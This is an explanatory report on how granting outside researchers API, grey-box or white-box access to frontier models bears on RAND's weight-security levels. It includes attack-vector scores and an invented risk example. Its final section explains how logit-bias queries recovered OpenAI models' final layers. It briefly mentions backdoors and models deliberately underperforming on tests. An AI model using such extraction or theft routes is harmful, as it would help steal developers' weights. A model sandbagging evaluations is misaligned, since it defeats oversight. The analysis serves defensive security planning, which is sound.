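# Outside researchers' access to AI models and the security levels of model weights

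## Security levels, attackers and the kinds of access researchers seek

Model weights are the learned numbers that encode what an AI model can do. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, mostly keep the weights on machines they control and let customers use the models over the internet. Outside researchers often want more access than customers get. They test models for dangerous abilities, study what goes on inside them and check developers' safety claims. Some of that work requires access to a model's internals, which can also give a thief a way to reach the weights.

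Suppose an outside laboratory asks to read a frontier model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes between receiving a prompt and giving an answer. The developer has said publicly that it protects its weights at a certain level on the five-level security scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND. If the developer grants the request, which level can it still claim?

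RAND's scale grades defenses against the theft of model weights, while separate work classifies the kinds of access outside researchers have to models. Neither was designed to address the other's subject, so conclusions drawn from combining them are inferences that neither states.

### What a thief gains

Training a frontier model costs far more than running one. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the layout of the network that the weights fit into, but that is a much smaller secret, and RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich,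 Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research know-how, points out that a stolen weight file works at once, while a stolen training technique helps only those who have the computers, data and engineers to use it.

A developer also cannot recall or disable a stolen copy, whereas it can close the account of a customer it catches misusing its service. Whoever holds the stolen file can copy it again. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly, and points to press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

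Frontier models' weights take up terabytes, which makes it easier to notice or block an attempt to move them, and most people who use a model never need to read the weight file. RAND therefore relies heavily on software that lets people use the weights without being able to copy them. The hard part of the laboratory's request is whether such software can also serve a researcher who wants access to the model's internals.

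The levels measure only protection against the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. A researcher who used a legitimate account to plan a cyberattack could do serious harm without lowering the developer's security level.

### Five classes of attacker and five levels

Attackers differ in money, skill, staff, time and the access they start with. RAND combines these factors into one scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, on which each class can do whatever the classes below it can. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to withstand the attacker class of the same number.

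| Attacker class | Staff | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has access instead | SL3 |
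| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including espionage | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | SL5 |

The attacker's budget rises tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. OC4 and OC5 also differ more in how much the attacker wants the target than in who the attacker is. By RAND's definitions, the most capable states can each run more than a hundred OC4 operations a year, but they run only a handful at OC5. A developer's exposure to OC5 attacks therefore depends on how highly a foreign government ranks the developer's model as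 a target, which the developer has no good way of knowing.

RAND is less confident about SL5 than about the lower security levels. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers that level is meant to stop, or most of them. It says only that one could plausibly claim the same of a system at SL5, and in 2024 it judged that level out of reach for the time being.

OC3 is the attacker class that matters most for research access because it is the first to include insiders. RAND groups them with crime syndicates because a robust defense costs about the same against either, though the measures only partly overlap. Its example of an insider is a senior member of the research team. The SL2 threat model leaves insiders out, and RAND warns that they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. RAND does not say where an outside researcher with granted access belongs. Going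 by the definitions, such a person looks much like an insider, and so does anyone who steals that person's login. If that is right, a developer at SL1 or SL2 has not promised to withstand a dishonest outside researcher.

A claim to have reached a security level is less definite than the numbering suggests. RAND gives a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that roughly achieve it. It compiled these benchmarks with the help of interviews with 32 experts and offers them as guidance, not as a standard for certification. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some held that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others held that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that claims SL4 is therefore claiming to match a compromise between experts who disagreed quite deeply about what that level requires.

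### Routes to the weights

RAND catalogs 38 attack vectors, methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights even when they do not deliver them alone, and scores each for each class of attacker. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorized code, usually through flaws in the target's software (four vectors);
- compromising existing credentials, for example by tricking an employee out of a password (four);
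- undermining the access control system itself, as with a planted backdoor or broken encryption (four);
- bypassing the primary security system altogether, for instance through a less protected copy (three);
- AI-specific attacks, among them attempts to work out or imitate the model from its answers (five);
- nontrivial access to data or networks, such as wiretaps and signals that leak from hardware (three);
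- unauthorized physical access, from a stray USB stick to a military takeover (seven);
- supply chain attacks through vendors, equipment or third-party code (three);
- human intelligence, including bribery, extortion and the placing of recruits (five).

Strong defenses against one category of attack do not make up for weak defenses against another. A data center that nobody can break into is little help if a bribed employee can send out the model weights. Likewise, if one research arrangement would stop only an amateur, a competent attacker will go through it even if the rest of the developer's defenses meet SL4.

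RAND also names five environments in which a developer must protect a model: model training; the research environment, for work such as fine-tuning large trained models; internal deployment for the developer's own use; public API deployment; and on-premises deployment, where a separate organization runs the model independently. An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software send requests to the model.

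Two of these environments already resemble research access. RAND's public API deployment includes ordinary queries, the release of token likelihoods (often called logprobs, the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens) and fine-tuning by customers. A researcher who gets only those functions uses access that the deployment already provides. On-premises deployment gives another organization a complete model, which is roughly the position of a university that receives a copy of the weights. No environment in the list specifically covers researchers who read activations, whether over a network or at the developer's offices. The closest match is the research environment, where the outsider would be doing work that a developer would normally give to its own staff.

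### Why researchers want to look inside

Some outside testing requires only sending a model prompts and reading its answers. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat this black-box access as the minimum an auditor needs. They note that repeated queries are easy to run, work on any kind of model, and produce results that reflect how the system would behave in practice.

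The argument for deeper access is that researchers who see only a model's answers can miss flaws. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) begins with the point that there are far too many possible inputs to test. Almost any set of test questions will miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase. Researchers who see only answers also cannot tell whether a behavior comes from the model or from the filters around it, and a developer who knows the test can correct the model's behavior on those questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

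Access to a model's internals gives researchers more ways to test it. Gradients, which show how changing a value would change the model's output error, let a tester calculate which change to a prompt will push the model toward a failure. Fine-tuning, which is further training on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed but not removed. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, can look for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's outputs.

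The best evidence on how many researchers need this is a few years old. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) examined 66 AI safety papers and drew on interviews with 12 researchers. None of the 25 interpretability papers, and none of the 19 on aligning models with users' wishes, relied on an API alone. Most studied models that the researchers' own organization had built or models with openly available weights. Five of the 15 papers on evaluating models used only an API. The sample leans toward industry because it began with the publications of five AI companies and research groups, but the interviews suggest a similar pattern. Evaluators said that plenty of useful work remained to be done using only prompts and answers, while one researcher said that interpretability currently needs "everything". Seven of the 12 interviewees said that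 access often decided whether a project went ahead.

Bucknall and Trager also drew up the inventory from which much later work on access descends. It has five categories:

- sampling, which covers prompts and answers, the raw scores behind each token (logits) and control over how the model picks its next token;
- fine-tuning, with the researcher's own data or own measure of error;
- inspecting internals such as parameters, activations and gradients;
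- modifying those internals while the model runs;
- a "meta" category of training data, earlier snapshots, related models and technical information.

According to the inventory, a researcher can train a probe, a small classifier that detects some feature in a model's activations, without seeing the activation values. A researcher can also switch off part of a model and observe the effect without knowing the original values. This matters for security because the developer can, in principle, run the computation and return only the result. Interviewees disagreed about how far this approach could go, and one objected that any such service would still reveal a good deal about the model's architecture.

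### Three access levels

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels to make it concrete. The levels cover access to the model, information about it and time to study it. Only access to the model is directly relevant to the theft of weights.

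AL1 is a generous form of black-box access. Evaluators can query the model before release, read its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), turn safety filters on or off, and test versions without the usual training against harmful answers. AL2, or grey-box access, also lets them fine-tune the model on their own data, control sampling, and see token log-probabilities and the safety filters' responses. AL3, or white-box access, adds full access to activations, gradients and logits, direct access to the filters, and fine-tuning with a custom measure of error.

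With AL1, an evaluator can find out whether a model will do something dangerous when asked, and how much of its good behavior comes from the filters. With AL2, the evaluator can estimate some probabilities directly instead of sampling repeatedly, and can fine-tune the model to get a better idea of the most it could do. AL3 lets the evaluator study the model's mechanisms, including looking for signs that it is deliberately underperforming on a test.

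The boundary between AL2 and AL3 is slightly unclear. Charnock and colleagues list some activations under grey-box access in their general taxonomy, but their definition of AL2 does not include them. The laboratory that wants to read activations is therefore asking for part of AL3.

In practice, access is usually lower on the scale, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found that developers had offered parts of AL2 at various times, but that as of January 2026 no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model. They consider AL2 unlikely to pose significant security risks and white-box access the riskiest of all. Both judgments seem reasonable, but they do not say which class of attacker either one assumes, and a risk that is negligible with OC2 attackers may be serious with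 OC4 attackers.

### Five arrangements

An access level specifies what a researcher can do with a model, but not where the weights are during that work, which greatly affects the risk of theft. Five arrangements illustrate the difference.

| Arrangement | What the researcher does | Where the weights are | Access level |
|---|---|---|---|
| API queries | Sends prompts and reads answers, sometimes with token probabilities | Developer's servers | AL1, or AL2 with probabilities |
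| API fine-tuning | Submits training examples, then queries the altered model | Developer's servers | AL2 |
| Remote internals | Reads activations and gradients and runs custom code over a network | Developer's servers | AL3 |
| On-site work | Does similar work inside the developer's premises | Developer's own systems | AL3 |
| Transferred copy | Runs and studies the model at another institution | That institution's machines, as well as the developer's | AL3 |

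The last of these is a policy option under consideration. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, says structured access could include giving vetted researchers a model's weights while withholding them from the general public. AL3 does not require this, and a developer could meet its definition by giving researchers a copy of the weights, a well-built remote interface or a desk in the developer's building. Charnock and colleagues recommend APIs and on-site evaluation to reduce the risk of white-box access. They treat these as safeguards that a developer may add, so no one can tell from the label AL3 alone whether they are in place.

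Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box" access for a safer arrangement in which a researcher can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of audit techniques, this arrangement permits the same attacks, interpretability methods and forms of fine-tuning as full white-box access, and the ability to copy the parameters is the only difference they list.

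In principle, the laboratory could get its activations by any of the three routes and do much the same science, but each route would give an attacker a different task. Over a remote connection, the attacker has to defeat the interface between the researcher and the weights. On the developer's premises, the attacker may already be inside the building or may have recruited someone who is. Once a copy of the weights has gone to another institution, the attacker can ignore the developer's defenses and test that institution's instead.

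## How attack methods are matched to security levels and to access

Each of those tasks draws on some of the 38 attack vectors in RAND's catalog. RAND scored these vectors and used the scores to decide which security level should first include a defense against each one, so the scores are a natural starting point for judging which level a research arrangement puts at risk. They can't be applied directly, though, because RAND mostly scored attackers who have to gain access on their own, and a researcher who has been granted access doesn't.

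### How RAND scored the attack vectors

The scores in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) come from the same 32 experts who helped RAND with the benchmarks. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security jobs. Six worked on information security for government, six worked in the security industry, and four were independent AI experts with experience at frontier organizations. Only two specialized in insider threats, which is few given how closely some research access resembles an insider's.

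The experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack vector was for each class of attacker. RAND showed them draft scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could debate. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. The published scores are rough, rounded averages, and RAND discarded expert claims that were contradicted by known cases.

A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance that a single operation succeeds. Each further step adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with ordinary, widely available protections, equivalent to its SL1 benchmark. If a vector is a way to defeat a particular defense, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed the victim had that defense. An attack counts as a success if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if several more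 steps remain. Breaking into a random company laptop with no useful permissions doesn't count.

Each score probably measures how often a method helps attackers make progress, which is usually more often than it gets them the weights. For example, amateurs (OC1) get a 3 for social engineering, which means tricking people into giving up passwords or access, against a victim with SL1 defenses. That is a 40 to 60 percent chance of success, even though SL1 is supposed to thwart amateurs. Counting partial progress as success would explain the mismatch, since an amateur may well trick an employee into giving up a password and still get nowhere near the weights.

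Each score also applies to one operation against one target. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success rises when many attackers try. A vector with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt scores 1, but ten independent attempts would have about a 65 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

### The rule that assigns a vector to a level

RAND puts a defense against a vector in the vector's first relevant level, which is the lowest security level where the vector scores above 1 for the matching attacker class. In prompt-triggered code execution, an attacker sends a prompt that makes the developer's systems run the attacker's code. This vector scores 2 for OC1, so its first relevant level is SL1. In model extraction, an attacker works out weights from a model's answers. This vector scores 1 for OC1, OC2 and OC3 and 2 for OC4, so its first relevant level is SL4.

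The table gives RAND's scores for 16 attack vectors that bear on research access or show how the scores vary. The levels in the last column follow from RAND's rule.

| Attack vector | What the attacker does | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | First relevant level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities with a patch | Attacks software that the victim hasn't updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
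| Social engineering | Tricks people into giving up access | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | Gets code to run by means of a prompt | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Additional copies | Takes a less protected copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Portable devices | Plants a rigged USB stick or cable | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | SL1 |
| Individual zero-days | Finds and uses a flaw not yet known to defenders | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
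| Flaws in the machine-learning stack | Attacks the software that runs the model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL2 |
| Zero-days at scale | Draws on a large supply of such unknown flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Model distillation | Trains an imitation on the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | SL3 |
| Direct physical access | Reaches sensitive machines in person | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | SL3 |
| Bribes and cooperation | Pays or persuades someone with access | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
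| Organizationally approved access | Uses access that the organization has approved | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | SL3 |
| Model extraction | Works out weights from the model's answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Side-channel attacks | Reads signals that leak from hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Candidate placement | Gets a recruit hired by the developer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | Seizes the site by force | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

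Under the rule, ten of the 38 vectors become relevant at SL1, five at SL2, fourteen at SL3, eight at SL4 and one at SL5. In its text, RAND counts eight vectors that are out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for stronger attackers, while its table of scores shows nine. The extra one may be military takeover, for which only OC5 scores above 1.

The rule loses a lot of information. SL3 is the first relevant level for both bribery and distillation, but an OC3 attacker has a 60 to 80 percent chance with bribery and only a 20 to 40 percent chance with distillation. A developer that has just decided to aim for SL3 should probably worry about bribery first.

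Besides the rule, RAND considered how measures work together, the need for several layers of defense, and experts' objections. Its benchmarks therefore spread the response to a vector over several levels. Planted devices score 2 even for amateurs, and RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a machine. Yet routine sweeps of the premises for unauthorized devices appear only in the SL3 benchmark. Prompt-triggered code execution is already relevant at SL1, but the first measures for making the model itself harder to manipulate through prompts appear at SL2. The first relevant level is best understood as the point where a developer should start defending against a vector, and meeting that level's benchmark doesn't necessarily block every attack of that kind.

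Some scores also deserve more trust than others. RAND's experts largely agreed about conventional hacking and about the weaker attackers. They disagreed widely about physical break-ins, supply chains and human intelligence, and their answers varied especially on side-channel attacks and zero-days at scale. Most agreed that nobody knew what the scores for the AI-specific vectors should be. Research through an API depends heavily on those AI-specific scores, and research on the developer's premises depends on the physical and human ones, so neither rests on the most reliable scores.

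### Why the scores do not apply directly to researchers

Each score combines three conditions: the victim has the weakness, the attacker can exploit it, and the attacker is willing to go ahead despite the cost and risk. The attacker's ability includes completing any earlier steps the attack requires, such as bribing an employee or getting a machine on the internal network. If those steps are difficult, the score is lower.

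A grant of research access removes some of that difficulty. For example, an attack on the machine-learning stack might require first a foothold on an internal system and then a flaw in the software that runs the model. If the developer lets a researcher run custom code on that system, the researcher already has the foothold. The published score of 2 for OC2 includes the difficulty of getting that foothold, so it is too low for this case. RAND gives no separate figures for the steps, so readers cannot calculate the right score by removing the first step.

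A graduate student with $1,000 and a login to a developer's research system is also hard to place in an attacker class. The student has an amateur's budget, but the login puts them closer to the OC3 insiders, since OC1 and OC2 attackers start with no access. An ordinary API account probably shouldn't change anyone's class, since anybody can buy one. The comparison with insiders starts to apply when a researcher gets access that customers don't.

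Even the OC3 scores may not fit a researcher, because RAND based each one on the member of the class who is best at that attack. The 2 for distillation may reflect a syndicate with $1 million to spend on queries and computing, which would make it too high for a lone researcher. The 4 for bribery describes someone who has to find and pay an insider, but a researcher who has already decided to steal the weights doesn't need to bribe anyone.

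An outside attacker can also exploit an honest researcher by stealing a login, infecting a laptop or applying pressure. The attacker then has the researcher's access as well as the money and skills of its own class. A state operation that takes over a university account, for example, is still OC4, but it starts with some of the access it needs. The risks from dishonest researchers and from exploited ones therefore need separate estimates. At the higher security levels, exploited researchers are probably the greater danger.

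Access doesn't make a military takeover any easier, and it could even make a researcher less willing to attempt a theft. Unlike a remote hacker, who has a fair chance of never being identified, the researcher is known to the developer by name, has signed a contract and may be recorded during the session. These deterrents don't work on someone who has stolen the researcher's login.

Judging by its name, organizationally approved access is the attack vector in the catalog closest to research access. Its score of 2 for OC3 and first relevant level of SL3 are consistent with the comparison with insiders. But that score also covers an arbitrary attacker who still has to obtain approval, so it doesn't measure the chance of theft once a developer has approved access.

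### Finding the binding weakness

The first relevant level is the security level at which an attack vector begins to matter. A developer considering a research request is concerned instead with whether granting it would make theft easier than it already is. That depends on the binding weakness, which is the easiest path to the weights that remains once the other measures of a security level are in place.

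For each security level, an assessor can estimate how likely the matching class of attacker is to reach the weights by each complete path, with that level's measures in place. The path with the highest chance of success determines how secure the weights are at that level. A research arrangement weakens the level if the path through it has the highest chance. The assessor can then identify the lowest level at which this happens.

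All the numbers in the following example are invented. A developer lets an outside laboratory read activations over a network, and it leaves that connection unchanged while it improves the rest of its security. The path through the connection has three steps. The attacker has to take over a researcher's account, get through the interface to the weights, and move the weights out without anyone stopping the transfer. Multiplying the chances of the three steps gives the chance for the whole path:

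- OC2 attacker against SL2: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3 percent
- OC3 attacker against SL3: 0.6 × 0.25 × 0.6 = 9 percent
- OC4 attacker against SL4: 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30 percent

The developer then compares these results with the other paths.

| Path to the weights (invented figures) | OC2 against SL2 | OC3 against SL3 | OC4 against SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen employee login | **15%** | 10% | 8% |
| Bribed employee | 2% | **14%** | 10% |
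| Compromised software supplier | 5% | 12% | **12%** |
| Research connection | 3% | 9% | **30%** |

An attacker's best path is a stolen employee login at SL2 and a bribed employee at SL3. The research connection adds some risk at both levels. At SL4 it becomes the best path, because the attacker is stronger and the SL4 measures have made the other paths harder, while the connection itself is unchanged. Without the connection, the best path at SL4 would be the supplier, at 12 percent.

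If the researcher is dishonest, nobody has to take over the account, so the first factor becomes 1. At SL3 this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.6, or 15 percent, just above the bribed employee's 14 percent. The connection therefore becomes the weakest point one level earlier than it does with an honest researcher. This probably overstates the danger, since a lone researcher is likely to be worse than a crime syndicate at breaking through the interface. Still, the weakest point can depend on which kind of attacker the developer has in mind.

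If the developer rebuilt the interface so that an OC4 attacker had only a 10 percent chance of getting through it, the chance of success along the whole path would fall to 6 percent (0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75), and the supplier would again be the weakest point. The researcher could keep the same scientific access. No published source gives real values for these factors, so in practice the comparison has to rest on which security measures an arrangement leaves out and which of RAND's attack vectors those measures would have blocked.

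### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

RAND's scores vary with the attacker and don't cover research access. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) present a more recent table, the Access–Risk Matrix, which varies with research access instead of the attacker. They built it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defense and security research institute in London, and consulted 39 experts, mainly through three online workshops between October and December 2025. The participants included evaluators, cybersecurity specialists, and people from government and frontier laboratories. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how dangerous outside access appears, but evaluators also contributed to the matrix.

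The matrix lists kinds of access down one side, including queries, reading a model's internals, changing them, and access to training data or computing infrastructure. Across the top it lists risks such as model theft, tampering, accidental exposure and stolen credentials. Hurel and colleagues rate the combinations as follows:

- HIGH means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and the attack would be significantly harder without it.
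- MED means that the access meaningfully helps the attack without being its main mechanism.
- LOW means that the contribution is indirect or limited.

These ratings measure how much the access contributes to an attack, not how likely the attack is to succeed, so a HIGH rating has no equivalent on RAND's scale from 1 to 5. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and expect people to revise them for particular cases.

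Only four kinds of access have a rating for model theft. The first three columns below come from the matrix, and the last two are inferences from combining the matrix with RAND's scores.

| Access | Theft rating | Main route to theft | Closest RAND vector | First relevant level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and answers | MED | Systematic querying to copy the model | Model distillation | SL3 |
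| Reading internals | HIGH | Direct removal of the weights | Additional copies, if the researcher receives the weights; flaws in the machine-learning stack, if software stands in between | SL1 or SL2 |
| Changing internals | MED | Removal of the weights, with safety training stripped out | Flaws in the machine-learning stack | SL2 |
| Computing infrastructure | MED | Side-channel attacks | Side-channel attacks | SL4 |

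Combining the two sources shows differences between risks that share a rating. Queries and computing infrastructure both have a MED rating in the matrix, but distillation is already feasible for OC3 attackers, while side-channel attacks score above 1 only from OC4 upward. A developer aiming for SL3 would therefore have reason to limit a researcher's queries before addressing signals from the hardware. The matrix alone doesn't support that order because it has no attacker classes or security levels. Elsewhere, Hurel and colleagues do name likely culprits for each risk (states and competitors for model theft) and plot threats by the attacker's sophistication, but neither is part of the ratings.

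Matching attack methods to both security levels and access also helps explain an apparent disagreement. Charnock and colleagues thought grey-box access unlikely to pose significant security risks, whereas Hurel and colleagues rate the theft risk from queries at AL1 and AL2 as MED. Both views can be right because the risk depends on the attacker. By RAND's scores, distillation has almost no chance of success for amateurs and lone professionals, but roughly an even chance for a top-priority state operation.

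The HIGH rating for reading internals needs the most explanation, because Hurel and colleagues put activations, architecture and the weights themselves in one row. Someone who can read the weights hardly needs another attack, and that alone would justify the rating. A laboratory that wants only activations gets the same rating, although it would still have to get past whatever separates the activations from the weights. The row also doesn't distinguish between a remote connection, work at the developer's office and a copy held at a university. The rating is therefore a reason to examine such a request closely, but the arrangement has to be judged by what stands between the researcher and the weight file.

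In the worked example, the first step was taking over a researcher's account. Credential compromise has its own column in the matrix, with a rating of at least MED for every kind of access in the table above and HIGH for computing infrastructure. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risk with a theft from August 2025. Attackers stole the access tokens of Drift, an outside company's chatbot that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and used them to take large amounts of data. The businesses had approved the connection, so the stolen tokens gave the attackers the same access as Drift. A compromised evaluator could expose a developer in the same way.

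### How far the 2024 scores have aged

RAND scored what attackers could do in 2024 and warned that some of it might change substantially. It used an asterisk to mark seven vectors that could change very rapidly: social engineering, password cracking and the five AI-specific ones. The general search for zero-days has no asterisk, but AI has since improved a great deal at it.

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) simulated attack on a small, poorly defended company network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from Zero Energy, a much harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to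 Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

The quickest run would need only a small fraction of the time and budget that RAND's scale gives an amateur. Yet RAND scored amateurs 1 for finding zero-days and 2 for expanding their access once inside a network. Those scores now look too low for anyone who can use such a model freely.

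The test conditions limit the comparison. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't describe what a member of the public could do with them. Thesis9 adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of a security team matters most for weight theft, because the SL3 benchmark relies heavily on people and software that look for unusual behavior. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the cybersecurity testing company Irregular, found a similar limit. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every network-attack and vulnerability-research challenge, but it scored only 52 percent at evading detection, compared with 51 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not successfully attack any fully hardened target.

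Before releasing Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model can reach that level by finding and building working zero-day exploits in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. RAND gave only state operations a better-than-even chance of drawing on zero-days at scale, scoring them 4 and 5. A model at the Critical level would give whoever controlled it access to much the same supply of zero-days.

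Attacks outside the laboratory have changed less dramatically. In late November, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. Cheap open models and illegal resellers of API access had helped lower attackers' costs, but the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. RAND had already given amateurs a score of 3 for attacking unpatched software. If AI lets each attacker try far more targets, the danger grows even where the score for a single operation stays the same.

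Defenders have the same tools. Earlier in November, the center's chief executive, Richard Horne, said AI was helping people find and fix vulnerabilities faster than ever. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Horne as saying that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. A developer that installs such fixes promptly could end up more secure. A developer will benefit less if it runs custom research software that has few users and no outsiders looking for its flaws. An interface built for a handful of outside researchers is likely to be software of this kind.

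The change would mostly affect the lower attacker classes, because RAND had already given OC4 and OC5 scores of 4 or 5 for zero-days. If the score of amateurs (OC1) for individual zero-days rose from 1 to 2, that attack would first become relevant at SL1 instead of SL2. If OC2's score for zero-days at scale rose to 2, that attack would first become relevant at SL2 instead of SL3. Bribery, candidate placement and armed break-ins would stay at their current levels, since they don't depend on finding software flaws.

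Older security assessments are therefore most out of date for research arrangements that rely on software to keep researchers away from the weights. In the invented example, an OC3 attacker had a 25 percent chance of getting through the interface. If AI doubled that chance, the attacker's chance of succeeding through the research connection would rise from 9 to 18 percent, above the 14 percent for bribing an employee. AI would probably also help with attacks through the stolen login and the software supplier, so the research connection wouldn't necessarily become the weakest path. But a developer that judged such an interface safe enough for SL3 in 2024 would need to test it again against attackers using current models.

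## Querying a model through an API

The simplest research interface accepts a prompt and returns text. Some versions also return logits, the raw scores the model gives to possible tokens, or the log-probabilities calculated from them. The weights stay on the developer's servers. This setup counts as a "permitted interface" under RAND's SL3 benchmark if only text goes in and only tokens or logits come out. A permitted interface is a software route to the weights that makes copying them hard.

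An attacker who can only query the model can still try to work out its weights from its answers, or train an imitation on those answers. They can also look for a prompt that makes the developer's systems run the attacker's code. If their own account doesn't give them enough access, they can steal a researcher's.

### Working out the weights from the answers

Every answer a model gives depends on its weights, so enough answers might reveal them. RAND's experts disagreed about whether this attack, called model extraction, was plausible, with views "ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible". The best evidence for the "easy" view comes from *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered part of some commercial OpenAI models through the ordinary API.

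Their attack targets the model's last step. By then the model has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and the length of that list is the hidden dimension. The last step multiplies the list by a matrix W, the final layer, to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = W × hidden state

If the hidden dimension is h and the vocabulary has l tokens, W has l rows and h columns. l is much larger than h. Meta's first LLaMA models, for example, had vocabularies of 32,000 tokens and hidden dimensions between 4,096 and 8,192.

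The logits therefore vary in far fewer dimensions than there are logits. In a toy model with a hidden dimension of 2 and a vocabulary of 5, every prompt produces five logits, but each set of five is a weighted sum of the same two columns of W, so all the sets lie on one plane in five-dimensional space. Once an attacker has two sets that are not multiples of each other, every further set is a weighted sum of those two.

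An attacker can find h by sending random prompts and counting how many sets of logits are independent of each other. When Carlini and colleagues tried this on Pythia-1.4B, an open model, the count stopped rising at 2,048, the model's hidden dimension. The same data gives the attacker W, but multiplied by an unknown h × h matrix. In the toy example, the attacker would know the plane but not which two directions on it the model uses as its axes. Carlini and colleagues proved that logits alone can't remove this ambiguity for a standard transformer, the design that most language models use.

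Commercial APIs didn't return complete logits, so the attack first had to reconstruct them. OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, compared them with a fifth, reference token, and corrected for the bias. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, recovering all the logits for one prompt takes about 25,000 queries, although finding the hidden dimension requires only some of the logits.

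OpenAI gave permission for tests on five models that it offered in January 2024.

| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Queries to find it | Cost to find it | Cost of the whole final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
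| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were right and asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo. The researchers extracted the whole final layer only from ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterward.

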